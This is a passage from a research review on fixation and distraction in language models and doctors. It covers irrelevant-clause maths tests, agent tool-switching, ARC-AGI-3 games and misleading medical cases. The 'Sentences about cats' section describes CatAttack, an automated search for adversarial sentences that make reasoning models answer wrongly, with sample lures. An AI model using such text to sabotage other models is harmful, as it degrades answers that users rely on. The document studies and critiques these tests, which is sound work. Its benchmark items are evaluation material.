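In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt the test with the missing control. They started with problem outlines that left names and numbers blank. Claude Opus 4.7 generated three irrelevant clauses for each outline, and the researchers chose one that was tempting but left the answer unchanged. They then wrote a filler clause that used the same number in a context unrelated to the calculation, and padded it to the same length. In the kiwi problem, for example, a filler might mention that the orchard is on Route 5.

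The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, which has no reasoning mode. In the relevant experiments, Qu and Gomes prompted it to think step by step. They found 346 problems that it solved with the filler clause but got wrong with the misleading one. The filler clause also added length and an unneeded number, so neither can explain those failures. The likely cause is what the misleading clause seemed to require.

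The model's working is consistent with this. In 720 of its wrong answers, the working included a number that appeared only in the irrelevant clause. This is good evidence of fixation, though a model can also mention such a number, correctly ignore it and then make a different mistake. The evidence would be stronger if Qu and Gomes had counted how many final answers matched the result of using the irrelevant clause in the calculation.

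The 720 errors were also unevenly spread, coming from only 37 outlines, while the full set of ordinary problems had at least 100. Evidently, some clauses were much more misleading than others, or some problems were much easier to disrupt. The average drop in accuracy on such a test depends heavily on which clauses its makers chose, so two versions of GSM-NoOp could give quite different results for the same model.

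*DAGGER* (2026) tested small open-weight models on word problems in Bengali. With five solved examples and step-by-step prompting, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems when they contained irrelevant material. Llama 3 8B lost only 3.2 points on another set, but its accuracy started at just 26.4%. This left less room for a drop, so the small loss is weak evidence that the model resists irrelevant material.

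The most harmful additions were quantities belonging to someone or something else related to the problem, such as (to invent an example) the number of apples the main character's brother has. Error rates on these problems ranged from 46% to 94%. This fits the idea that a lure has to be plausible to work. Lure errors would also be easy to count here, because the experimenter can work out beforehand what answer a solver would get by including the brother's apples.

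Models trained to reason did better, and Qwen 3 8B had the best overall score, with 71.4% correct. But the reasoning models still lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points when the problems contained irrelevant material. At least for models of this size, reasoning reduced the damage but took about 3,100 tokens per problem, roughly five times as many as the other models used. The models tested are older and far smaller than the best models of late 2026, whose losses would probably differ in size.

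### Sentences about cats

In March 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues reported that adding the irrelevant sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to a mathematics problem more than doubled a model's chance of getting the problem wrong. They found the sentence with CatAttack, an automated search for short pieces of text that cause errors in whatever problem they follow.

The search uses one language model to propose additions to a problem and a second, DeepSeek V3, to try to solve the result. If V3 gets it wrong, the search keeps the addition as a candidate. V3 is cheap to test on because it doesn't write out long reasoning. The team then tried the successful additions on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and on a smaller model trained to imitate it. They reported that the likelihood of a wrong answer rose by more than 300%. Answers also became longer, which makes a model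 slower and more expensive to run even when it gets the problem right.

A large percentage increase can still mean few errors. If a model normally gets 2 problems in 100 wrong, a 300% increase brings that to 8. CatAttack shows that harmful irrelevant sentences exist and that sentences found with one model can work on another. But these sentences came from a search for text that causes errors, so an ordinary irrelevant remark in a question would probably do less harm.

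The cat sentence seems to be purely a distraction, since it contains no number and suggests no method. CatAttack's other two additions are more misleading. One is advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, which is irrelevant to most problems but contains a percentage that a model could mistakenly use, especially in a problem about money. The other is the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", which is a lure because it names a wrong answer.

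Combining the three in one error rate hides this difference. A model that answers 175 has followed a suggestion, perhaps because it took the question as a hint from someone who knew the answer, while a model that gives some other wrong number after reading about cats has not. The two failures may need different remedies. Deleting irrelevant sentences would help with the cats but not with a suggested answer, which is relevant to the problem but wrong.

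DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025, and newer models may not share its weakness. More recent work on reasoning models uses harder problems and longer distractions, where the effects can look different. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compares how models solve 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems with short answers when each problem appears on its own and when it appears in the middle of irrelevant context. In one condition, a single message contains two unrelated problems, and the researchers halve the length of the reasoning to get a figure for each. They report that irrelevant context makes reasoning shorter, the opposite of what CatAttack's sentences did. Both results can hold, since a strange sentence after a problem may give a model something extra to puzzle over, whereas a second problem gives it other work to do. Longer answers are therefore not a dependable sign of distraction.

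In these tests the second problem is a fairly clean distraction, because it doesn't suggest an answer to the first. Other researchers write distractors meant to resemble the problem as closely as possible. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used a language model to generate long documents on the same topic as each problem. The model had strict instructions to leave the correct answer unchanged, and was also told to write text that would "echo surface details, typical pitfalls, or near-miss reasoning".

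A document like that is a realistic test, because someone who searches the web for help with a problem will find plenty of pages that are long, relevant-looking and subtly wrong. It can harm the model's performance by giving it much more to read or by leading it through a typical mistake. To learn which of these is responsible, a researcher would need a second document of the same length and on the same topic, without the near-miss reasoning.

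## Methods that stop working during a session

People who solve Luchins's jar problems pick up the habit of repeating one method during the test, so an experimenter can control how much practice they get and compare them with solvers who had none. Researchers have tried to do the same with language models, usually by letting one method succeed for a while and then changing the task.

### Sums in two orders

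Haq and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two Llama models equations from Marci DeCaro's 2016 study of people. Half of the equations have to be added up in full, and the other half allow a shortcut. One of DeCaro's groups began with the long equations and the other with the shortcut ones. She reported that the resulting mental set made people less flexible in their choice of method and limited their understanding of the mathematics.

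The January 2025 version for models found a less clear effect. Seeing earlier equations mostly helped. When told to work step by step, both Llama models improved from 50% to 66% on the shortcut equations after seeing the long ones, and GPT-4o stayed at 66%. Without that instruction, GPT-4o rose from 33% to 66%, and only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got worse, going from one correct answer to none. There were six equations of each type, so a single answer changes a score by about 17 points.

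Extra steps on the shortcut equations would be a better sign of mental set. But when the models answered correctly, they took one step without the step-by-step instruction and three with it, regardless of what they had seen before. Haq and colleagues interpret the three-step answers as a sign of mental set. A simpler explanation is that the models showed their working because the prompt asked for it.

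Haq and colleagues' answer key is also wrong for three of the twelve equations. For 15 + 3 + 9 = 13 + ?, for example, they give 11 instead of 14. If they marked the models against this key, a perfect solver would get 5 out of 6 on the long equations and 4 out of 6 on the shortcut ones. GPT-4o got exactly these scores with step-by-step working, and no model did better in any condition. GPT-4o may have made no mistakes, in which case its scores could not have risen.

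### Sorting cards by a changing rule

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s, the old method stops working partway through. The solver sees four cards, say one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles, and has to match a new card to one of them. A card with two red circles matches the triangle by colour, the stars by number and the blue circles by shape. The experimenter says only whether each choice is right. After several right choices in a row, the rule changes without warning.

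Unlike the critical jar problems, the card-sorting task gives solvers feedback that they should stop using the old method. Someone who keeps sorting by colour after the rule has changed is told "wrong" whenever the colour match differs from the correct one.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave the test to ten models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning mode on. The prompt included all the earlier moves and feedback, so the models didn't have to remember them. A solver completed a rule by getting five cards in a row right, and the score for that rule was 5 divided by the number of guesses it took. Someone who makes one mistake, concludes that the rule has changed and picks the new one straight away therefore gets

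5 ÷ 6 = 0.83

On card sorting, eleven people averaged 0.78 from memory and 0.84 when they could see the record of their moves. The best models matched or outperformed people when the cards were described in words. Models did worse when they saw the cards as pictures. Even then, more of them reached the human range on card sorting than on the benchmark's other two tests, which use abstract patterns and a search for hidden tokens. Guangfu Hao and colleagues had also reported in 2025 that models that accept images showed human-level flexibility on card sorting.

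Haznitrama and colleagues counted two types of error. A perseverative response follows a rule that feedback has already shown to be wrong. A failure to maintain set is a mistake made after the solver has found the right rule and applied it correctly three times in a row. Only perseveration looks like fixation. Failure to maintain set is closer to the opposite, because the solver abandons a method that works.

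The weaker models made both types of error on the picture version, mostly after they had found the right rule. Their perseverative responses are weaker evidence of fixation than the name suggests, because the count includes a return to any rule that feedback has eliminated, whereas the classic error is to stay with the rule that has just expired. A model that misreads a picture's colour may also seem to be following the wrong rule.

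### Tools that quietly fail

Models increasingly work as agents, calling tools such as a calendar search and reading the results before deciding what to do next. A tool that worked earlier in a session can stop working without warning. Ye (2026) tested this situation experimentally in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*.

The agent's job is to schedule meetings. It has fifteen tools for finding a free slot, in three groups of five called A, B and C. They all take the same inputs and return the same kind of result, and differ only in their names and descriptions. At any time only one group works, and a tool from another group returns a bare failure. Each turn brings a new request, and a session lasts up to 90 turns:

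1. From turn 1 to turn 15, only group A works.
2. From turn 16 to turn 40, only group B works.
3. At turn 41, Ye splits the session into three branches. In one, B goes on working. In another, A works again. In the last, C works for the first time.
4. At turn 66, the two branches in which the working group changed each split in three again, with A, B or C working from then on. The control branch does not split. Ye scores the first three branches at turn 65 and the six later ones at turn 90, which makes nine versions of the session.

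The branch where B keeps working is the control. The agents in all three branches have identical histories up to turn 40, so any later difference between them should come from the change in the tools. Few of the studies of altered puzzles or red herrings have such a well-matched comparison.

Ye's main measure is set-shifting accuracy. For each period after a change point, Ye takes the share of the agent's slot-finding calls that went to the working group, and then multiplies the shares together:

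set-shifting accuracy = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

An agent that sends 80% of its calls to the right group in one period and 50% in the next scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The product shrinks as periods are added, so comparisons between agents are fair only at the same point in the schedule.

Ye also recorded how often the agent completed the task. This requires at least one call to a working slot-finding tool, and calls to other groups don't count against it. These are the results for turns 41 to 65, with 16 runs per model and medium reasoning effort where the provider allowed that setting:

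| Model | Completed, B keeps working | Completed, back to A | Completed, C for the first time | Set-shifting accuracy with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 0.38 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 0.15 |

After the switch to C, GPT-5.5 had a much lower set-shifting accuracy than DeepSeek but completed far more of the tasks. It usually called C along with A or B, and each extra call lowered its score. The extra calls were wasteful, but they are hard to call fixation when the agent had found the tool that works. GPT-5.5 also varied its calls more, using the same combination of groups on every turn in only 9% of periods, compared with half or more for each of the other three models.

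Completion is therefore the better indicator of fixation here. The gap in completion between the control branch and the switch to C is 11 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 28 for DeepSeek, 40 for MiMo and 41 for Gemini. All four models did better after a return to A than after the switch to C, so a model seems to find a group more easily if it has already used that group successfully.

Even these gaps don't all come from habit, because an agent can only be stuck on B if it had settled on B. Ye counted an agent as settled if at least 80% of its calls went to B in the last five turns before the switch. DeepSeek met this standard in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When these models then failed to call C at all, they nearly always went back to B, much as Luchins's solvers did with their formula. MiMo had settled on B in only 2 runs. It mostly had trouble forming a habit, so its 40-point gap is weak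 evidence of trouble breaking one.

Some DeepSeek runs never reached group B. In one, the agent chose group A at the start and stayed with it through both changes. At turn 41 it tried two of A's five tools, noted "All failed", took a time from a different tool that compares time zones, and drafted the email. It did much the same for the next 24 turns, without trying any of the ten tools in the other groups.

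Ye ran a small follow-up to check whether the agents didn't understand what an unexplained failure meant. In it, the failed tools returned a message saying they were temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's set-shifting accuracy went from 0.06 to 0.05 and DeepSeek's from 0.36 to 0.34. The word "temporarily" may have been unhelpful, since it gives an agent a reason to retry the same tool later.

A direct instruction worked much better for two of the models. Ye told the agents to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded, to switch to another group as soon as it failed, and to avoid mixing groups in one turn. GPT-5.5's set-shifting accuracy, averaged over all nine versions of the session, rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. The instruction barely helped Gemini (0.25 to 0.32) or MiMo (0.13 to 0.15).

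Much of GPT-5.5's gain probably came from the advice not to mix groups, since the model was already finding the right group most of the time. DeepSeek, by contrast, had failed to call C on about 36% of turns when C was the working group. With the instruction, it called C on every such turn. But the instruction is a complete strategy for the test, unlike Luchins's "Don't be blind". Someone would have to foresee the problem to give an agent a similar instruction in ordinary use.

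The agents' behaviour also depended on how the tools were described. In two other settings, Ye described the groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers of the same thing. Agents used fewer groups per turn with the rival providers in 53 of 64 matched pairs, and in one setting GPT-5.5 used about one group instead of all five. The main experiment used neutral descriptions, so calling several groups there may have been a reasonable precaution.

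Ye is the sole author, and the tools were simulated. Four models are too few to support the paper's suggestion that more capable models hedge while less capable ones lock in. Claude Opus 4.8 did fit that pattern in six runs, completing 99% of tasks when C took over. The habits of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and MiMo also looked similar in four runs each with different agent software.

### Games without instructions

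ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games launched in March 2026 by ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models. Unlike Ye's agents, which knew their task, the player gets no instructions and has to work out both the controls and the goal by trying things.

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in May 2026, reviews 160 recorded runs by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. It mistook another game, about dipping a container in paint to copy a pattern, for one about sand. These misleading associations presumably came from training, though applying a familiar type of game is a looser use of training than reciting a known solution.

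A failure by Claude Opus 4.7 more closely resembles the water jar results. Opus won the first level of one game in 37 moves on the theory that a click teleported its character. The game actually required pushing and matching shapes, but the first level could be won with the wrong theory. On the second level, Opus concluded that it had to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. Unlike the formula Luchins's solvers had learned, which was correct for the earlier problems, Opus's theory was wrong from the start, even though the win suggested it was right.

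GPT-5.5 tended to fail in the opposite way, by not settling on a theory. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then compared the game to *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and the Tower of Hanoi without acting on the right idea. A model that fails this way isn't fixated, even if it scores no better than one that is.

The analysis gives useful examples but doesn't show how common fixation was. Other AI models did the initial search for failures and a person checked what they found, but ARC Prize doesn't report how many failures of each type there were. The analysis also included no matched games without the resemblance to *Breakout*, and GPT-5.5 might have failed those too.

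The scores are now far out of date. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). These scores all come from ARC Prize's standard set-up. When the software kept the model's reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%.

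That difference affects how to read the earlier failures. The Decoder reports that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% under the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports keeping the reasoning and summarising older material when the record grew too long. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the paint game, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

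A player who forgets rejecting an idea may well try it again, which looks like clinging to a wrong theory in a recording. Some of the apparent fixation in the May runs could therefore have been forgetting. The models in these games evidently gained more from remembering what they had tried, although Smith and Blankenship thought that forgetting helps people escape a misleading clue. Forgetting can't explain Ye's results, because those agents had access to their full history throughout and some still went back to the tools that had failed.

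An agent can make use of a failure by recording it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents entered in ARC Prize's 2026 competition that test their theories about a game with short bursts of moves, then record in files which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. The agents use an open-weight model, run on a single graphics card, and scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, so it is unclear how much recording the rejected rules contributed.

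## Medical cases built to mislead

In medicine, the familiar answer is usually right, but missing an exception can kill a patient. Researchers have therefore written cases in which the obvious diagnosis is wrong and tested both language models and doctors on them.

### The bias trap rate

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 5,383 matched pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In one pair, the patient is a 22-year-old man who smokes. He has sudden, stabbing chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. At least one of his relatives has had a collapsed lung.

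In the control case, the patient himself has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is that it has happened again. In the trap case, he has had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, and the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, in which a clot travels to the lungs. Everything else is the same, including the family history. The model in Chen and colleagues' example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

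To make the pairs, the researchers took simulated patients from an existing dataset and kept those for whom two diseases were almost equally probable. They then used a language model to replace the evidence for the first disease with evidence for the second. They kept a pair only if the new evidence pointed to the second disease according to at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Four doctors reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1% of them.

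The main measure is the bias trap rate:

bias trap rate = pairs with the control right and the same diagnosis repeated on the trap ÷ pairs with the control right

This rate isolates fixation better than plain accuracy on the trap cases. It leaves out pairs where the model failed the control, which removes many errors caused by knowing too little about the diseases or misreading the patient's story. It also counts only lure errors, which here means answers that repeat the control's diagnosis.

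Chen and colleagues prompted all the models to think step by step, and some, such as DeepSeek-R1, are also reasoning models. The last three columns below divide up the pairs whose control the model got right:

| Model | Controls right | Trap: repeated the control's diagnosis | Trap: right | Trap: other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
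| Kimi K2 | 48% | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Lingshu 7B (medical) | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

When GPT-5 misdiagnosed one of these misleading cases, it repeated the old diagnosis 73% of the time. Random errors would produce that diagnosis far less often, even if only a handful of the 49 diseases fit a given patient.

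But the controls should be easy, ordinary cases, and no model in the table got more than 54% of them right. A model that can't tell a collapsed lung from an embolism might diagnose a collapsed lung for both patients, get the control right by luck, and be counted as trapped. A third version of the case, with the clot but without the family history, would show whether the model could diagnose the embolism when nothing suggested a different diagnosis. The judging step is somewhat reassuring because all three judges were also among the models tested, and they could often recognise the right diagnosis when someone proposed it, though that is easier than thinking of it.

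Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more prone to the effect because they have learned the usual patterns too well. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-5 had a higher trap rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both got 29% of the traps right. Each model's trap rate also covers only the pairs whose controls it solved, so the two rates come from different sets of pairs. Lingshu 7B had the lowest trap rate in the table, but nobody would choose it over the other models for diagnosis.

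GPT-5 sorted its own failures by how it had handled the changed evidence, and people checked a subset. In about 35% it never mentioned the evidence, in 43% it mentioned the evidence but didn't think it through, and in 22% it explained the evidence away. The text presents the last two figures as shares of the cases where GPT-5 did mention the evidence, but all three add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all failures.

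The family history in the collapsed-lung case may strongly push models toward the wrong diagnosis. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes cases in which a relative had myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Deleting that detail made two models much less confident that the patient had it too, and one of them, BioMistral, changed its diagnosis. These were selected examples, and some loss of confidence is appropriate because a family history is often real evidence.

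As a remedy, Chen and colleagues built software that makes a model list the patient's findings, look up what separates the candidate diseases, and work out what else should be present if each diagnosis were true. With Qwen3 32B, the software lowered the trap rate from 43% to 34%. It also raised accuracy on the controls from 40% to 69%, so a large part of the benefit was better diagnosis in general. Among pairs where the model answered the control correctly, the share where it also answered the trap correctly rose only from 29% to 35%.

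### Errors in both directions

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) has 217 pairs about pregnancy and child health, all written by specialists. The controls are easier. GPT-5.4 got 77.4% of them right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 82.0%, and both had trap rates of about 26%. The paper doesn't say whether reasoning mode was on.

Adewuyi and colleagues count any wrong diagnosis on the changed case as falling into the trap. By that definition, GPT-5's rate on MedEinst would be 71%. The gap between 71% and 26% could be due to better models, clearer cases or both.

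Counting every error also mixes fixation with ordinary unreliability. The paper gives full results for one set-up, in which GPT-4o could consult medical reference texts: 94 pairs with both cases right, 61 with only the original right, 36 with only the changed case right, and 26 with neither. Of the 155 original cases GPT-4o got right, it got the changed version wrong in 61, a trap rate of 39%. Of the 130 changed cases it got right, it got the original wrong in 36, or 28%. Fixation on the original diagnosis can't explain those 36 errors, so a good part of the 39% is probably ordinary error too.

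### Questions that punish a reflex

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which a habitual medical response leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient on blood thinners has become less alert. This would normally suggest bleeding in the brain and call for an urgent scan, but the patient was born without a brain. The right choice is to ask for more information, an option that 53 of the questions include.

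Five doctors averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50%, and o1 with 48%, all prompted to work step by step. On a question about an unreliable blood pressure reading, o1 proposed measuring the pressure on the patient's forehead and made up a special cuff to do it.

A model can answer almost all ordinary medical exam questions correctly and still fail half of those written to mislead it. On MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, o1 scored 96.5%, the highest of any model on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard when the company stopped testing new models on it in 2026.

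Newer models have since caught up with the doctors. Shidara, Prem and colleagues reported in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (January 2026) that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75% at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast also did about as well as the doctors, while models without reasoning still did poorly. The questions are public, so some of the improvement may come from training on them.

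Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the doctors got wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 reliably got 55% of these right and reliably got 25% wrong. Shidara and colleagues take this as a sign that models may be less prone to fixation than people. But choosing questions because doctors failed them biases the comparison in the model's favor. A fair comparison would also include questions chosen because the models failed them.

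Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally shown that the questions measure the Einstellung effect. None of the questions has a matched version without the lure, so a wrong answer could come from a gap in knowledge, although three doctors judged the questions suitable for medical graduates. A model that just became more willing to ask for information would also score higher.

Suhana Bedi and colleagues tested models on ordinary exam questions and on versions that replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, accuracy fell by 36.8 points for GPT-4o but only 8.8 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The change removes the familiar answer without adding a lure, and it forces the solver to reject every other option, so the drop isn't a clean measure of fixation.

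### Doctors who settle too early

In medicine, premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before considering enough of the evidence. The best experiments on it add a distracting finding to a case, one strongly associated with a disease the patient doesn't have.

In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014), 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) diagnosed cases with and without distracting findings. On complex cases, they got 43% right without a distracting finding, 36% when one came near the end, and 18% when one came at the beginning. The text was otherwise the same, so the order in which doctors receive the facts can greatly affect their accuracy.

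Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, repeated the experiment with 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates. One case describes a heavy drinker with abdominal pain and an irregular liver. He has cirrhosis, but the case mentions an operation for prostate cancer five years ago to suggest that the cancer has come back.

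An early distraction lowered the students' average score from 0.27 to 0.11 out of 1 and raised the share of diagnoses that matched the distraction from 13% to 33%. This 20-point increase is larger than the 16-point loss in accuracy, so these errors account for the whole loss and also replaced some other errors. Few of the studies of language models show fixation this clearly.

The students also spent 11% less time per word on these cases, as one would expect if they had already made up their minds. But the instructions told them to work quickly and stated that first impressions are often correct.

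*Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility* (Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues, 2024) found that 68 residents in the Netherlands, by contrast, took longer over cases with a distraction and were less confident about them. Residents who knew more about what distinguishes similar diseases gave the diagnosis the distraction suggested less often, although they took no longer than the others. Stopping too soon therefore can't be the whole explanation for such errors. Expertise can also cause fixation, as it did for Wiley's baseball fans, but here the relevant knowledge protected against it.

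In a related experiment, doctors saw a disease in one set of cases and then diagnosed similar-looking cases of other diseases. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, doctors with less knowledge wrongly gave the earlier diagnosis in an average of 0.97 of four cases, compared with 0.35 for those with more. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes a later attempt to induce this error in residents, but it largely failed.

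### Asking doctors to think again

Prompts to reconsider have mixed results. HealthDay reports that second-year residents scored 1.55 on cases resembling ones they had just seen and 2.19 on other cases. Going back over the similar cases in a structured way raised their score on those cases to 2.03. *From Classroom to Clinic* summarises another experiment, in which reflection reduced 79 residents' acceptance of misleading referral diagnoses from 25.9% to 17.6%.

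Medical students seem to gain less from reflection. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* reports that students kept their first diagnosis 83% of the time, and when they changed it, they were as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. But *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* found that reflection made students more accurate at diagnosing skin conditions.

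The difference is most likely because reconsidering only helps someone who knows enough to recognise the better answer. In Ran and colleagues' physics problems, warning models that a formula had failed helped far less than giving them the right one, which fits this explanation. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* also points out that reflection may work mainly by giving doctors more time.

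### From written cases to patients

Written cases are good for finding out what causes an error, because an experimenter can change one fact and keep the rest. They are a much worse guide to what would happen in a hospital. A doctor who saw the 22-year-old smoker wouldn't have to choose between a collapsed lung and a clot from his history alone, because scans could show which it was. The danger is that the doctor is too sure of the first diagnosis to order the right scan, and MedEinst doesn't test for that.

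Patients' information also arrives bit by bit, and doctors partly decide what to ask. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* describes a randomised trial with a patient simulator, in which doctors who had received a diagnosis beforehand asked fewer questions, whether or not it was right. A wrong one often led to a wrong final diagnosis. (Wrong advice from an AI comes up in *What this means for people and models that check work*.)

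*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) gave models evidence in stages and inserted misleading findings into 318 cases. Stronger misleading findings lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points, and the models still leaned towards the wrong disease after all the original evidence had arrived. Some of that is reasonable, because the inserted findings pointed to the wrong disease. The models' reactions to additions with no new information are harder to defend. Their next response differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on whether the addition repeated an earlier finding or was irrelevant text.

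Real patients don't describe their symptoms like textbooks either, and the wording can change a model's diagnosis. In one case from *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), 8 of 11 models diagnosed Pick's disease, a form of dementia, when the case was written in a clinician's words. When the same facts were told in a voice shaped by the patient's culture, 8 of 11 chose a different dementia. A model could therefore diagnose every misleading case written in clinical language correctly and still misdiagnose a patient in a consultation. Few researchers check for this, and Bedi told PsyPost that fewer than 5% of papers test language models on real patient data.

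A trap rate also doesn't measure how often a model would be wrong in a clinic, because that depends on how common such cases are. If 2% of patients are exceptions and a model misdiagnoses half of them, those errors affect 1% of all patients. A model that rejects the obvious diagnosis more often might misdiagnose only a quarter of the exceptions, which would spare 0.5% of all patients a wrong diagnosis. But if it also misdiagnoses an extra 1% of ordinary patients, it makes more mistakes overall. It could still be the better choice if the exceptions are dangerous, such as embolisms, and the extra mistakes are harmless.

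## Evidence from reasoning traces and model internals

When a model misdiagnoses a smoker whose history includes a blood clot, it may have overlooked the clot or considered and dismissed it. The wrong diagnosis alone doesn't show which, but researchers can look for evidence in the model's reasoning trace or in the numbers it computes to produce each token.

### Noticing a condition and overriding it

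Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested models on 164 altered problems. Eighty of these are well-known puzzles with a small change that makes the answer obvious. One is based on Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, in which rabbits breed every month and the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the number never changes. One reasoning model identified this but rejected the literal reading as trivial, assumed that the infertility was temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci numbers.

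Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which models override a condition:

- In "interpretation overload", the model considers several readings of a plain condition and drifts between them.
- In "input distrust", it assumes a typo or a translation mistake. One model took the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs.
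- In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or the most prominent.

To separate overriding from plain misunderstanding, they had GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt. If any of it resembled the correct solution, they counted the model as having noticed the condition. Four of the models can run with reasoning mode on or off, and these are their results on the puzzles:

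| Model | Noticed, reasoning off | Noticed, reasoning on | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 84% | 96% | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3 235B | 86% | 97% | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 80% | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 94% | 66% | 66% |

With reasoning on, the Qwen models identified the condition more often but solved far fewer puzzles. Every prompt asked for step-by-step working, so the models wrote some out in both modes. Only the mode changed, so this is causal evidence that long reasoning hurt three of the four models. But the 80 puzzles are based on only ten ideas, so a model that mishandles one idea may fail several puzzles.

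The other 84 problems come from school mathematics competitions, and reasoning lowered all four models' scores on them by 2 to 30 points. These results are less trustworthy because the answer key contains mistakes. Three of six sample problems in the paper have faulty answers. For the equation (x² + 2x + 1) ÷ (x² − 1) = 2, the key includes x = −1 as a solution, although it makes the denominator zero. A model that correctly gives only x = 3 would be marked wrong.

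Jang and colleagues also measured how much of each trace resembled the solution to the original problem:

contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution ÷ all paragraphs

Accuracy hardly changed until this ratio reached about 40%, then dropped sharply, so models can evidently spend some time on the old method and still recover. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, the ratio rose as the trace went on. This rise is only correlated with the errors and may not cause them, since a model that has already settled on the old method will naturally keep writing about it.

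Telling Qwen3 32B that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions raised its score on one set of altered mathematics problems from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording.

### Changes of approach within a trace

Traces sometimes contain a sentence like "Wait, let's re-evaluate", followed by a new method and a correct answer. This looks like a person escaping a wrong start. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether such changes of approach help. They trained small open-weight models, mainly Qwen2.5 1.5B, to reason about mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the solver slides blocks aside to free a car. They collected more than a million traces from different stages of training.

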